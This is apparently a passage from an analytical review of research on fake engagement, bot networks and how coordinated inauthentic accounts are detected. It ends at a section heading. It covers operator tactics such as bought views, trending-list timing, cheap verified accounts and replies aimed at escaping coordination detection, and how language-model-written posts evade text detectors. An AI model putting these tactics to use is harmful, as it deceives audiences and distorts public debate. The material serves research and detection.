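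### Bots that spread hashtags

Followers who see several accounts use the same hashtag can tell those accounts apart, whereas a vote count doesn't identify the voters. In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used this to test whether people respond to the number of times they see something or, as theories of complex contagion predict, to the number of sources it comes from.

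Students on a graduate course in Denmark built 39 Twitter bots that looked like people from the San Francisco area, with invented interests and profile pictures. When someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. By November 2014 the bots had about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed more than one bot. Over the next two and a half weeks, the bots promoted eight new hashtags, such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger. They posted original tweets and retweeted one another, so someone who followed only one bot might still see messages from several.

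The researchers then fitted two models to the followers' retweets. The simple contagion model counts every tweet a person sees. The complex one counts only distinct sources, and the probability of retweeting rises sharply around a threshold number of them. The complex model fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

The researchers could not observe which tweets a follower had seen, so they repeated the comparison for a range of assumed probabilities of seeing a tweet. If three bots each send a follower two tweets, and the follower has a 20 per cent chance of seeing any one of them, the follower sees an average of 1.2 tweets from 1.08 bots. Counting tweets and counting sources then give nearly the same result. The complex model performed better at every assumed probability, but only slightly better when the probability was below 10 per cent.

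Two features of the design weaken the conclusion that the number of sources is what matters. First, Mønsted and colleagues mention that most bots took part only once in each campaign, so the data contain relatively few cases of one account repeating itself, which is the comparison of interest. Second, the models differ both in what they count and in the shape of the curve. A threshold model based on the total number of tweets might have fitted well too, but the researchers did not report one.

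Second, the researchers did not randomly assign people to follow one bot or several. They argue that bots reduce the problem of homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, which makes connected people act alike without copying each other. But someone who follows back five strangers may be more willing to retweet strangers than someone who follows back one. The bots also sought out accounts that routinely follow others back, some of which were bots. The researchers had their bots unfollow the obvious bots, but may have missed others.

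Still, the experiment shows that people will retweet content from coordinated accounts they mistake for ordinary users, and it gives some support to the idea that a network of accounts is more effective than one persistent account. If users share content only after seeing it from a minimum number of sources, removing a few accounts from a network could reduce sharing more than proportionally, because some followers would no longer see enough sources.

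Indiana University's review board approved the study, but the followers did not consent to it. The researchers chose mostly harmless or helpful messages, although one hashtag spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. They knew of the controversy over Facebook's experiments on its users. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of research on how behaviour spreads, describes a 2014 Facebook experiment in which researchers reduced the positive or negative content in people's feeds and found that this changed the emotional tone of their posts.

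### Awards from people and bots

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing how fake approval affects the person who receives it, which mock feeds can't do. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced Reddit users to nine groups of about 270.

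One group received nothing. In the other eight, the author received a one-dollar award, shown as a badge below the contribution, and a short private message. The sender looked like either an ordinary person or a bot, which introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the contribution had won a lottery. Both kinds of account ran on the same software, and the praise was unrelated to what the author had written.

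None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. Recipients of a lottery award from a bot made fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Recipients often sent a private message of thanks when the award seemed to come from a human, but much less often when it came from a bot, so at least some noticed who had sent it.

The evidence for the apparent fall in activity is weaker than these p-values suggest. The researchers had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected values after seeing the unexpected results. If no award had any effect and the eight comparisons with the control group were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 34 per cent. A standard correction would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.00625, and neither result meets that threshold. The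 study also measured many other outcomes. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that their one positive finding, that recipients' later contributions got more votes after moral praise that appeared to come from a human, does not hold under a stricter test.

An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards did increase activity. It used anonymous awards and groups about three times as large, and it took place before Reddit replaced its award system, a decision many users disliked. Any of these differences could have affected the results. Halfway through the newer experiment, Reddit also changed how it notified people about awards, and it secretly restricted two of the "human" accounts, so some recipients may never have seen their awards.

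The new experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) compared Reddit users who had received positive feedback with similar users who had not, across 11 million posts. Those with feedback posted about 2 per cent more per day, a difference far too small for the new experiment to detect reliably with 270 people in each group. Their posts also scored 57 per cent higher, but the study did not assign feedback at random, so they may have been better or more committed writers to begin with.

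Researchers can avoid some of the problems with consent by recruiting people to a private space on a real platform. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), 520 Americans discussed political issues for four weeks in six private Reddit communities. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* reports that participants who received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to write again the next day. But other participants cast those votes, so the finding has the same weakness as the comparison of existing Reddit users. People who know they are in a study may also write more than they otherwise would.

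The award experiment provides little evidence about how an audience responds to a high count, because it measured what authors did next. Someone who buys likes for a post mainly wants to influence its readers. Awards could make posts more attractive to readers even if they don't motivate the authors.

### How much activity each planted action produced

Planted votes, ratings and donations influenced people much more reliably than planted signatures or awards. The experiments that report averages allow an estimate of how much human activity the planted actions set off.

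| Planted action | Average extra response from other people |
|---|---|
| One upvote on a Reddit post | About 3 points |
| One "very helpful" rating on Epinions | 3.5 positive ratings |
| One donation on Kickstarter | 1.4 donations |
| 12 signatures on Change.org | 0.6 signatures, not statistically significant |
| 54 additional signatures on Change.org | 0.3 signatures |
| One award to a Reddit author | No detectable increase in contributions |

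Part of the difference probably comes from what people were asked to do. An upvote takes one click under a pseudonym, while a signature commits someone to a political cause. Ranking also matters, since it could multiply the effect of a vote on a Reddit post but not of the signatures in the larger petition experiment. Ranking isn't essential, though, because Muchnik and his colleagues found a 25 per cent increase on a site where votes did not affect a comment's position.

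An operator couldn't estimate the effect of buying votes by multiplying the figures in the top rows by the number purchased. Those figures describe the effect of the first vote, rating or donation for something with hardly any support. The second Kickstarter experiment suggests that later ones add much less, so two hundred purchased upvotes would be very unlikely to bring in six hundred genuine ones.

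## How fake engagement is supplied and how coordinated accounts are detected

The researchers who planted votes on Reddit knew which votes were fake because they had cast them. Anyone studying a real operation has to find the fake accounts first, and errors in detection carry over into estimates of how much sharing those accounts induced. For example, if researchers mistake ordinary users for bots, they will also attribute the sharing those users prompted to bots.

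### What operators do to popularity cues

The simplest tactic is to buy likes, views, comments or followers from one of the many websites that sell them. Operators can also use their own accounts to reshare posts in bulk. Alliance4Europe (2026) describes a network on X that had mostly retweeted Dutch-language political content since October 2025, with the party Forum for Democracy benefiting most.

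The same network followed large numbers of small, anonymous accounts that posted polarising content. Extra followers can make an obscure account look established, and Alliance4Europe suggests they may also lead X to recommend the account's posts more widely. Fake followers remain in the account's follower count for later posts, whereas a fake like helps only one post.

Another tactic is to push a phrase onto a trending list. These lists usually favour phrases whose use is rising quickly over phrases that are already common, so operators concentrate their posts in a short period. Suppose people use one phrase 1,000 times an hour and another 20 times. If 300 accounts each post the second phrase twice within an hour, its total rises to 620. A list based on growth would then rank it above the first phrase, because its use has grown 31-fold. Spread over a month, the same 600 posts would add less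 than one an hour.

A trending list also shows the phrase to people who follow none of the accounts involved. It is harder to tell whether seeing it there leads them to join in, since phrases also trend because people are already interested in them.

### What test purchases reveal

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, regularly buys fake engagement to see whether platforms catch it. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) report on purchases made between September and November 2025. They registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement from ten providers. About 30,000 other accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares.

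Ten euros bought 156,000 views on X. A ready-made fake account cost about 0.8 euro cents on Instagram and 1.3 on X, but 71.5 on the Russian network VKontakte. The researchers checked several weeks later how much of what they had bought was still there.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
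| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the published figures conflict) |

The platforms removed an average of 50.4 per cent of the fake accounts, up from 13 per cent in 2024. But this average gives each platform equal weight, and it would be 43 per cent without VKontakte, which removed nearly all the accounts. VKontakte left the engagement from those accounts in place, so its users continued to see inflated counts.

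Removal after four weeks also does little to protect readers if most of a post's audience sees it on the first day. Slow delivery may hinder operators more than late removal does, because an operator who needs a high count in a post's first few minutes can't rely on likes that arrive two days later. Providers delivered about 76.5 per cent of the engagement within 72 hours, down from about 96 per cent in 2024, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret delays as a sign that platforms are blocking some of it.

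Reporting the accounts was less effective. No platform removed more than a quarter of the sample the researchers reported, and X removed only 2.5 per cent. X's figure is low partly because its own checks had already been successful, so the researchers could report only accounts that had survived five weeks of them.

The researchers also bought accounts that could run adverts. With adverts, unlike bought views, the platform itself shows the content to its users. For 130 euros, the adverts received 206,234 views and 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views. Another 121 euros paid for 17,442 fake comments. Platforms' defences again varied widely. Instagram adverts received more than three times as many fake comments as the researchers had ordered, while TikTok adverts received none.

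New fake accounts usually need a phone number that can receive a confirmation code, and vendors sell access to such numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these prices. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom.

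List prices can understate the cost of a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. If a vendor charges for failures, a 21 per cent success rate makes each working account almost five times as expensive as advertised.

Prices also provide indirect evidence of demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account in the country holding the election rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an operator can register an account in one country and use it in another. On the messaging apps, a foreign phone number would reveal that the account was not local. The rise suggests that more people wanted local accounts before elections,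 but some buyers may have been scammers or ordinary marketers.

These audits measure direct inflation and how long it lasts. The test posts were uncontroversial and came from newly registered accounts, so they provide little evidence of how a real audience would respond to the same likes on a political claim.

### Two campaigns in 2026

In September 2026, fabricated videos appeared on X in which celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats in November's midterm elections. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of them, all with the CNN logo. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the posts to Matryoshka, a Russian network that spreads fake stories through layers of accounts. The Insider withheld links to the posts to avoid spreading them, so readers can't check the attribution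 themselves.

Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the videos' view counts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's findings, reports that a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts. A video that real people were sharing would normally keep gaining some views and get a few likes. At the price in the NATO centre's audit, 200,000 views on X would cost about 13 euros, though the operators may have used their own bots.

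In the other case, X announced in late August 2026 that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it linked to China. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that 200 of them had posted text and cartoons blaming AI data centres for high electricity prices and strained power grids. X said these posts "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy".

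Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. The evidence doesn't fully support that claim, since people can read a post without liking it, and a search for one hashtag might miss accounts that got more engagement. X's announcement has 3.2 million views, so many more people probably heard about the campaign from X than from the campaign's own posts.

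The midterm case is strong evidence of an attempt to deceive, whoever was behind it. Someone deliberately put a CNN logo on a fabricated celebrity video, and paying for views makes sense only if someone wants the video to look popular. The cartoons about data centres are harder to interpret, because many Americans sincerely hold the same opinions. The evidence of deception there comes from X's judgment that the accounts were fake, which rests largely on signals that only X can see. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) explains that internet addresses and login patterns may convince a platform that a network operates from China without establishing who runs it.

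Neither case report measures how many people shared posts because of the operation, but an operation can't have induced more human shares of a post than the post's total shares. For the midterm clips with almost no reposts, that limit is close to zero, regardless of their view counts. This limit doesn't cover people who saved a clip and uploaded it elsewhere, or viewers who changed their minds without sharing anything.

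For more popular posts, the limit is too high to be useful. Meduza also describes videos from another Russian network that made baseless accusations against a Democratic candidate in Texas. One post received more than 1.3 million views. Someone could buy that many for about 83 euros, so the view count alone can't show whether the post had a huge audience or mostly fake views.

Low engagement is common in networks that platforms catch. DiResta reports that six Chinese and Iranian networks targeting the 2022 US midterms posted 705,864 tweets, of which 84 per cent received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, so an average would hide a few large exceptions. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* likewise found that most of the Russian and Chinese accounts it analysed received very little engagement. However, each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens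 of thousands of followers, and some of their likes and shares came from other fake accounts.

### Scoring one account at a time

An account classifier estimates how likely an account is to be a bot. Researchers collect accounts they believe they can label correctly and record measurable features of each one, such as how often it posts, when it was created and how many accounts it follows. They then train software to find the combinations of features that distinguish bots from people. The software gives each new account a score, and the researchers flag every account above a chosen threshold.

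A bot classifier that sounds accurate can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a classifier flags 80 per cent of the bots and 5 per cent of the human accounts. It flags 400 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 human accounts, so only 46 per cent of the 875 flagged accounts are bots.

The result depends heavily on how common bots are and how often the classifier wrongly flags people. Throughout the table, the classifier is assumed to catch 80 per cent of bots.

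| Bots among all accounts | People wrongly flagged | Bots among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 1% | 81% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

These errors can make human copying look like bot influence. Suppose each share by a bot leads to an average of 0.1 further shares by people, while each share by a person leads to 0.5, because people have real friends who pay attention to them. If all 875 flagged accounts share a post, the 400 bots lead to 40 further shares and the 475 people lead to about 238. A researcher who trusts the labels will attribute all 278 to bots, about seven times the correct number.

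Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct its estimate of how common bots are. They subtract the rate at which it wrongly flags people from the share of accounts it flagged, then divide by the difference between the rates at which it flags bots and people. In the example, it flagged 8.75 per cent of accounts, so the corrected figure is (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 5 per cent, which matches the true share. But the correction doesn't identify which of the flagged accounts are bots, so it can't correct an analysis of who copied whom.

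Error rates also differ between groups of users. A classifier that wrongly flags 5 per cent of people overall might flag 20 per cent of those who retweet dozens of political posts a day. If 1,000 such people and no bots spread a post, the classifier would flag about 200 of them as bots.

Simple rules for spotting fake accounts can also flag real users. Voinea, Adamescu and Hassan (2026), in *The Government Crisis and Manipulation on TikTok*, found that 53.1 per cent of the followers of accounts behind viral political videos in Romania had posted no videos, and that 52 per cent of comments were identical to others. Both figures are suspicious, but many real people use TikTok only to watch, and supporters often post the same slogan or emoji. Comparing the figures with those for popular non-political accounts would help show whether they are unusual.

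### Looking for accounts that act alike

Methods for detecting coordination compare accounts with each other. An account can look human and still stand out because it shares the same unusual posts as 50 others. This helps because a search for automation may miss fake accounts that paid people run by hand.

Cinelli and colleagues used such a method on 11.3 million tweets about the 2019 UK election from about 1.2 million accounts. They first listed the tweets each account had retweeted, then gave popular tweets less weight than obscure ones, because thousands of unconnected people retweet a party leader.

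In one common version of this weighting, a tweet's weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that retweeted it. Among a million accounts, a tweet that 100,000 retweeted has a weight of about 2.3, and one that ten retweeted has a weight of about 11.5.

The next step is to measure how similar each pair of accounts is. Cinelli and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 0 if two accounts have no retweets in common and 1 if their weighted lists match exactly. It is calculated by multiplying the two accounts' weights for each tweet, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose two accounts each retweet one popular tweet and one obscure one. Their similarity is 2.3² / (2.3² + 11.5²), or about 0.04, if they share only the popular tweet, and about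 0.96 if they share only the obscure one.

Researchers use these similarities to build a network in which more similar accounts have stronger links. Most links are weak and mean little, so researchers filter them out. Cinelli and colleagues kept the strongest 1 per cent and labelled every account that still had a link as coordinated. In many studies, researchers then look for groups of accounts with many links to each other and few to anyone else. They read each group's posts to work out whether it is, for example, a party's supporters or a spam operation.

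Some links are always the strongest, so keeping a fixed percentage of them would label some accounts as coordinated even if nobody had coordinated. Researchers can reduce this problem by shuffling the data at random, while keeping each account as active as before, and checking whether the real similarities are larger than those that arise by chance. This test can't rule out that accounts behave alike because they share interests.

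### Why enthusiastic users look coordinated

Suppose a little-known candidate posts ten tweets, and two volunteers, who have never met, each retweet eight of them. If they choose at random, they will have 6.4 retweets in common on average. If each tweet has the same weight and they retweet nothing else, their similarity will be about 0.8. The extra weight for obscure tweets makes this worse, because devoted supporters are the most likely to retweet them. Homophily alone can therefore make the two volunteers look coordinated.

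The bandwagon effect can also make people look coordinated. If a few hundred people retweet an obscure post because they saw that others had, their retweet histories become more alike. Methods that look for accounts acting at almost the same time have a related problem because a ranking system can show one post to thousands of people within minutes. In both cases, a researcher may mistake the crowd's reaction to a post for the campaign that promoted it.

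People on social media make similar mistakes without any software. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Widely shared posts claimed that supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and Britain's Reform UK had then gone quiet because many of them were Russian bots. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* compared these claims with its records. On the Sunday of the third strike, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 per cent fewer than a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, their Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent.

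The evidence most often cited for the claims was a chart of automated traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. Graphika's figures are good evidence that the strikes didn't silence these communities, but they don't prove that every account in them is genuine, because operators could have run fake accounts from elsewhere.

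### When language models write the posts

Language models make it easier to disguise a campaign because they can word the same claim in many ways, so researchers can no longer rely on finding identical text. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* summarises their findings. Software designed to recognise AI-written text failed to tell these accounts from human ones, but researchers could still detect their coordination because they replied to and retweeted each other.

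That case shows that varied writing doesn't hide coordination if the accounts still behave alike. Researchers can't infer from it how often AI-run networks escape detection, because they can describe only the networks they find.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines detection of artificial text with a search for patterns across many messages. Grimme mixed GPT-written messages into real streams of posts to check the detectors' accuracy. The best detector used RoBERTa, an older language model often adapted to classify text. Grimme then grouped its results by time, user and topic, and recovered clear patterns from the small artificial campaigns.

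Grouping messages by topic and time helps because a detector that is unreliable for single messages can still reveal a campaign. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. Among 200 human messages on one topic in one hour, it will flag about ten, and rarely more than 17. If 40 of the 200 are AI-written, it will flag about 40, far too many to be chance. The researcher still doesn't know exactly which messages are AI-written, but can tell that the group is unusual.

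This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated. If it tends to flag formal writing, a topic that attracts lawyers could look like a coordinated campaign. AI-written text also isn't necessarily fake engagement, because many real people use chatbots to help write their posts. Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Unlike in the artificial tests, there were no known correct answers to check the results against, so part of the increase in AI-written text may have come from ordinary users adopting the same tools.

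Some operators also avoid the links between accounts that coordination methods look for. In an analysis included in the NATO centre's report, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found that newer fake accounts interact less with each other and more with real people. They often comment under posts by journalists and influencers who already have an audience. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, describes a network of at least 686 accounts that used this tactic during the 2024 US election campaign. They made more than 130,000 posts, all replies in real users' threads. The replies received few likes or reposts but were sure to get some views.

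Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles in an online discussion of Russian drones entering Polish airspace and classified 22 per cent as inauthentic. Its analysts reviewed findings by hand, but the estimate is hard to assess without error rates. With the rates in the earlier example, about 23 per cent of the profiles would be fake. If the system wrongly flagged 20 per cent of genuine profiles instead of 5 per cent, the figure would be about 3 per cent.

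### What outside researchers can no longer see

The UK election study depended on data that Twitter then supplied for free. In 2023 the company ended free access, which makes it much harder for outside researchers to repeat such work on newer campaigns. A small sample of posts isn't a good substitute, because detecting coordination relies on finding the same action by both accounts. If two accounts have 20 retweets in common and a researcher receives a random 10 per cent of all retweets, the chance that the sample includes both accounts' retweets of any given post is 1 per cent. On average, the researcher will see 0.2 of the 20 matches, so the pair will usually appear to share no retweets.

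Researchers have also lost most of their access to the accounts that platforms remove. Twitter used to give outside groups data on the networks it had taken down, including the six that targeted the 2022 midterms, which it released on 26 October 2022, a day before Elon Musk bought the company. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. Some supported the platform's description of a network, and others didn't. DiResta has a personal interest in defending this work, but the case of the Chinese accounts illustrates its value. Linvill could check X's announcement only because Clemson had kept its own archive.

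Even full records of posts and retweets usually don't include who saw each post. Platforms have this information, but outside researchers have to guess it from who follows whom. They therefore can't tell whether a post failed because people ignored it or because the platform showed it to very few people. The companies' public reports don't provide this information either. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that X's latest transparency report covers 2024, and that Meta publishes figures on fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram.

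## Platform records of who shares after whom

Even when Twitter supplied retweet data for free, each record named only the person who retweeted and the author of the original tweet. If Ben retweets Ana's post, and Carla sees it only because of Ben and retweets it too, the record of Carla's retweet names Ana but not Ben. A cascade of a thousand retweets therefore looks like a star, with the author in the middle and everyone else one step away. A bot that passed the post on to hundreds of people looks the same in these records as one that nobody noticed.

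### Rebuilding a sharing cascade

Researchers usually work out who probably retweeted from whom by combining the times of the retweets with a list of who follows whom. They assume that each person retweeted from the most recent sharer they follow, because that copy is nearest the top of their feed. Suppose Ana posts at 9:00, Ben retweets at 9:10, Carla at 9:20 and Dev at 9:30. If Dev follows all three, the method links him to Carla. If he follows only Ana and Ben, it links him to Ben. If he follows none of them, it leaves him unconnected. Cinelli and colleagues, who used this method on the UK election data, assume that unconnected users found the post through Twitter's trends or search.

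The choice of links can greatly change how many separate cascades a study finds. In *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023), a study of Ireland's abortion referendum, follower links split the retweets of 15,340 tweets into 57,430 cascades, because many retweeters followed nobody who had shared the tweet before them. Links based on who had mentioned whom split the same retweets into 24,983. The study's main finding with both kinds of link was that polarisation affected how information spread.

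The assumption that people retweet only from accounts they follow has become less realistic. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, note that at least half of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. On Instagram, people spend only 7 per cent of their time on content from friends.

Researchers also disagree about which account to credit when there are several candidates. One rule in *The message does not matter* (2015) picks the followed account with the fewest followers among those that shared the message recently. DeVerna and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption, that accounts with more followers are more likely to be the source. They combine this with recency:

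probability = γ × (share of followers) + (1 − γ) × (share of recency)

γ sets how much follower counts matter relative to recency. Suppose Dev retweets 20 minutes after the author's post and 10 minutes after Carla's retweet, and these are the only two possible sources. The author has 900 followers and Carla has 100, so their shares of followers are 0.9 and 0.1. If a source's weight falls with the square of the time elapsed, their shares of recency are 0.2 and 0.8. For the same record, Carla's chance of being credited as the source of Dev's retweet is 62.5 per cent when γ is 0.25 and 27.5 per cent when γ is 0.75.

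DeVerna and colleagues applied this method to tweets about the 2022 US midterms and compared the results with Twitter's star-shaped records. The two rankings of accounts by influence had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.33, depending on the settings. At one setting, the two lists of the top 5 per cent shared about 10 per cent of their combined accounts. The researchers also rebuilt 28,062 older Twitter cascades in different ways. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, two versions of the same cascade shared fewer than a fifth of their combined links, even when they used the same settings and differed only by chance.

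Nobody knows which version is right, because no platform has published the true paths. Even complete click data would leave some cases unclear. If Dev sees Carla's retweet and then clicks the share button on Ana's original, it is unclear whether Carla or Ana should be credited. Researchers who worked with Meta to rebuild about a billion Facebook cascades credited the person whose share button the user had clicked, and acknowledged that this doesn't capture every way people become aware of a post.

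### Bots and low-credibility news in 2016 and 2017

The most prominent evidence that bots set off human sharing comes from the period around Donald Trump's first election. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) draws on 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 low-credibility websites. In a random sample of the accounts that posted these links, a bot classifier labelled 6 per cent as bots. Those 6 per cent produced 31 per cent of the tweets, so the average bot posted about seven times as many as the average human. A third of the most active accounts were likely bots.

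The 31 per cent is the share of tweets the bots posted themselves, which is direct inflation. It doesn't measure how many of the other 69 per cent depended on the bots.

Accounts that were likely bots were more common among an article's sharers in the first few seconds than among later ones. Shao and colleagues conjecture that this early activity exposed many users to the articles and helped them go viral. But they studied timing only in the 1,000 most viral stories. If automated accounts post every new article from a website as soon as it appears, bots will also be among the first to share articles that nobody reads.

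People retweeted articles posted by likely bots almost as much as those posted by other people. Shao and colleagues conclude that people collectively don't discriminate between the two. The retweets are good evidence that bots reached real users, but the data don't show how often people saw each kind of post. If people saw twice as many posts from bots, an equal number of retweets would mean they were half as willing to retweet a bot's post.

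Human tweets about an article also rose more than proportionally with bot tweets. If human tweets grew as the 1.2th power of bot tweets, for instance, an article with twice as many bot tweets would have 2.3 times as many human ones. Shao and colleagues interpret this as amplification and did not find the same pattern for articles by fact-checkers. However, operators may direct their bots to articles that are already taking off, and a sensational headline may attract both bots and people.

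Shao and colleagues also calculated how the retweet network would change if they removed accounts one at a time. Removing the most influential accounts, most of which were not bots, did the most damage to the network. Removing the likeliest bots was the second-best way to reduce the number of low-credibility articles in circulation. But the calculation deletes every retweet credited to a removed account, as if nobody who retweeted it would have come across the article elsewhere. It also uses Twitter's star-shaped records, which don't show how many people a bot reached by retweeting someone else's post.

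### Bots compared with prominent accounts

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, later found that bots attracted much less attention than prominent accounts. They studied about 880,000 Twitter users who discussed France's Yellow Vest protests in 2018 and 630,000 who discussed Catalonia's independence referendum in 2017. They labelled about four in ten as unverified bots. Fewer than 1 per cent were verified accounts with bot-like behaviour, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures. These verified accounts received far more retweets than the unverified bots, even after the researchers adjusted for follower counts. The unverified bots received only slightly more retweets than ordinary people.

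*#DebateNight* (2018) seems to contradict this. It found that bots were 2.5 times as influential as humans among 1.5 million users who tweeted about the first 2016 US presidential debate. The researchers averaged over all the ways a tweet could have spread instead of choosing one source for each retweet. But they compared bots with humans in general, most of whom are not prominent, and bots also did better than ordinary people in France and Catalonia. The researchers caution that classifiers often mistake accounts run by teams of people for bots, which could make bots look more influential.

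Retweets received are also a poor measure of the influence of accounts that mainly pass on other people's posts. In both protests, bots retweeted more than would be expected by chance, but Twitter credited any further retweets to whoever wrote the original post. Bots seldom wrote the most popular posts, but these results don't establish whether their retweets made other people's posts more popular.

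### Reach in the US and German elections

A post can collect many retweets without reaching anyone new if the accounts that retweet it have no followers. In *Not the Bots You Are Looking For*, Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues (2021) examined about 100 tweets by candidates in the 2016 US election and about 100 by candidates in the 2017 German election, along with their retweets. They measured whether a tweet reached new audiences by counting the followers the candidate gained while accounts were retweeting it.

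In the US sample, candidates gained more followers when the accounts retweeting a tweet had higher average bot scores. The German sample showed no reliable relationship. Boichak and colleagues say this is likely because accounts labelled as bots had large followings in the US sample, while many in the German sample had no followers. In the University of Sydney's *Can bots influence elections with the 'megaphone effect'?* (2021), Boichak compares retweets by bots without followers to a candidate yelling into a megaphone in an empty stadium.

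The US result is weaker than it first appears. In the regression, a rise of 0.1 in the average bot score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with about 1.4 million extra followers. One tweet's retweets could hardly have attracted so many. The model doesn't adjust for which candidate wrote the tweet or how long people kept retweeting it, so the result may partly reflect Trump's fast-growing following and the many bots his tweets attracted. Bots can also follow candidates. The standardised effect was 0.14 in the United States and 0.07 in Germany, but the German estimate was imprecise, so the results don't establish that the two countries differed.

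Boichak and colleagues also conclude that bots increased the number of retweets, but their regressions don't support this. In the US sample, tweets with higher average bot scores had fewer retweets, and in the German sample the two had no reliable relationship. The clearest sign of inflation is that some accounts retweeted the same tweet repeatedly. One tweet by Alice Weidel, a leading politician in the far-right AfD, received 1,212 retweets from only 266 accounts.

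### Where coordinated accounts sat in UK cascades

Cinelli and colleagues rebuilt the retweet cascades of 49,331 tweets from the 2019 UK election campaign. They had data on who followed whom, so they could estimate each account's position in a cascade as well as count its retweets. Of the 205,277 accounts that retweeted these tweets, 1,192 counted as coordinated.

| Average per account | Coordinated | Other |
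|---|---|---|
| Steps from the author | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes from the original tweet to the retweet | 259 | 354 |
| Accounts directly below it in the cascade | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts retweeted about an hour and a half sooner and were closer to the author in the retweet chain. These findings are not really separate, because the first person to retweet a post must be one step from the author and the second can be at most two steps away, while someone who retweets much later could be at the end of a long chain. An early retweeter also has more time to accumulate accounts below it in the chain.

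The difference in the last row may be noise. When Cinelli and colleagues drew random samples from their data, the average for coordinated accounts ranged from 0.37 to 1.53. They report the difference as statistically significant, but their test compares averages from 50,000 such samples, and with that many, even a tiny difference would be significant.

They also counted everyone below a coordinated account, including people several steps away, and found that these accounts were rarely in effective positions. In many cascades, removing the coordinated accounts would have left most of the tree intact.

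Cinelli and colleagues suggest that adding coordinated accounts stops helping once they make up about half of a cascade, because the proportion of links between coordinated and ordinary accounts rises until that point and then levels off. But those links include coordinated accounts retweeting ordinary ones, which doesn't show that anyone responded to the campaign. Random mixing would also produce a similar figure, since about half of all links would connect the two groups if half the accounts were coordinated. The apparent limit is therefore weak evidence about how many accounts an operator should use.

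### Why order is not proof of copying

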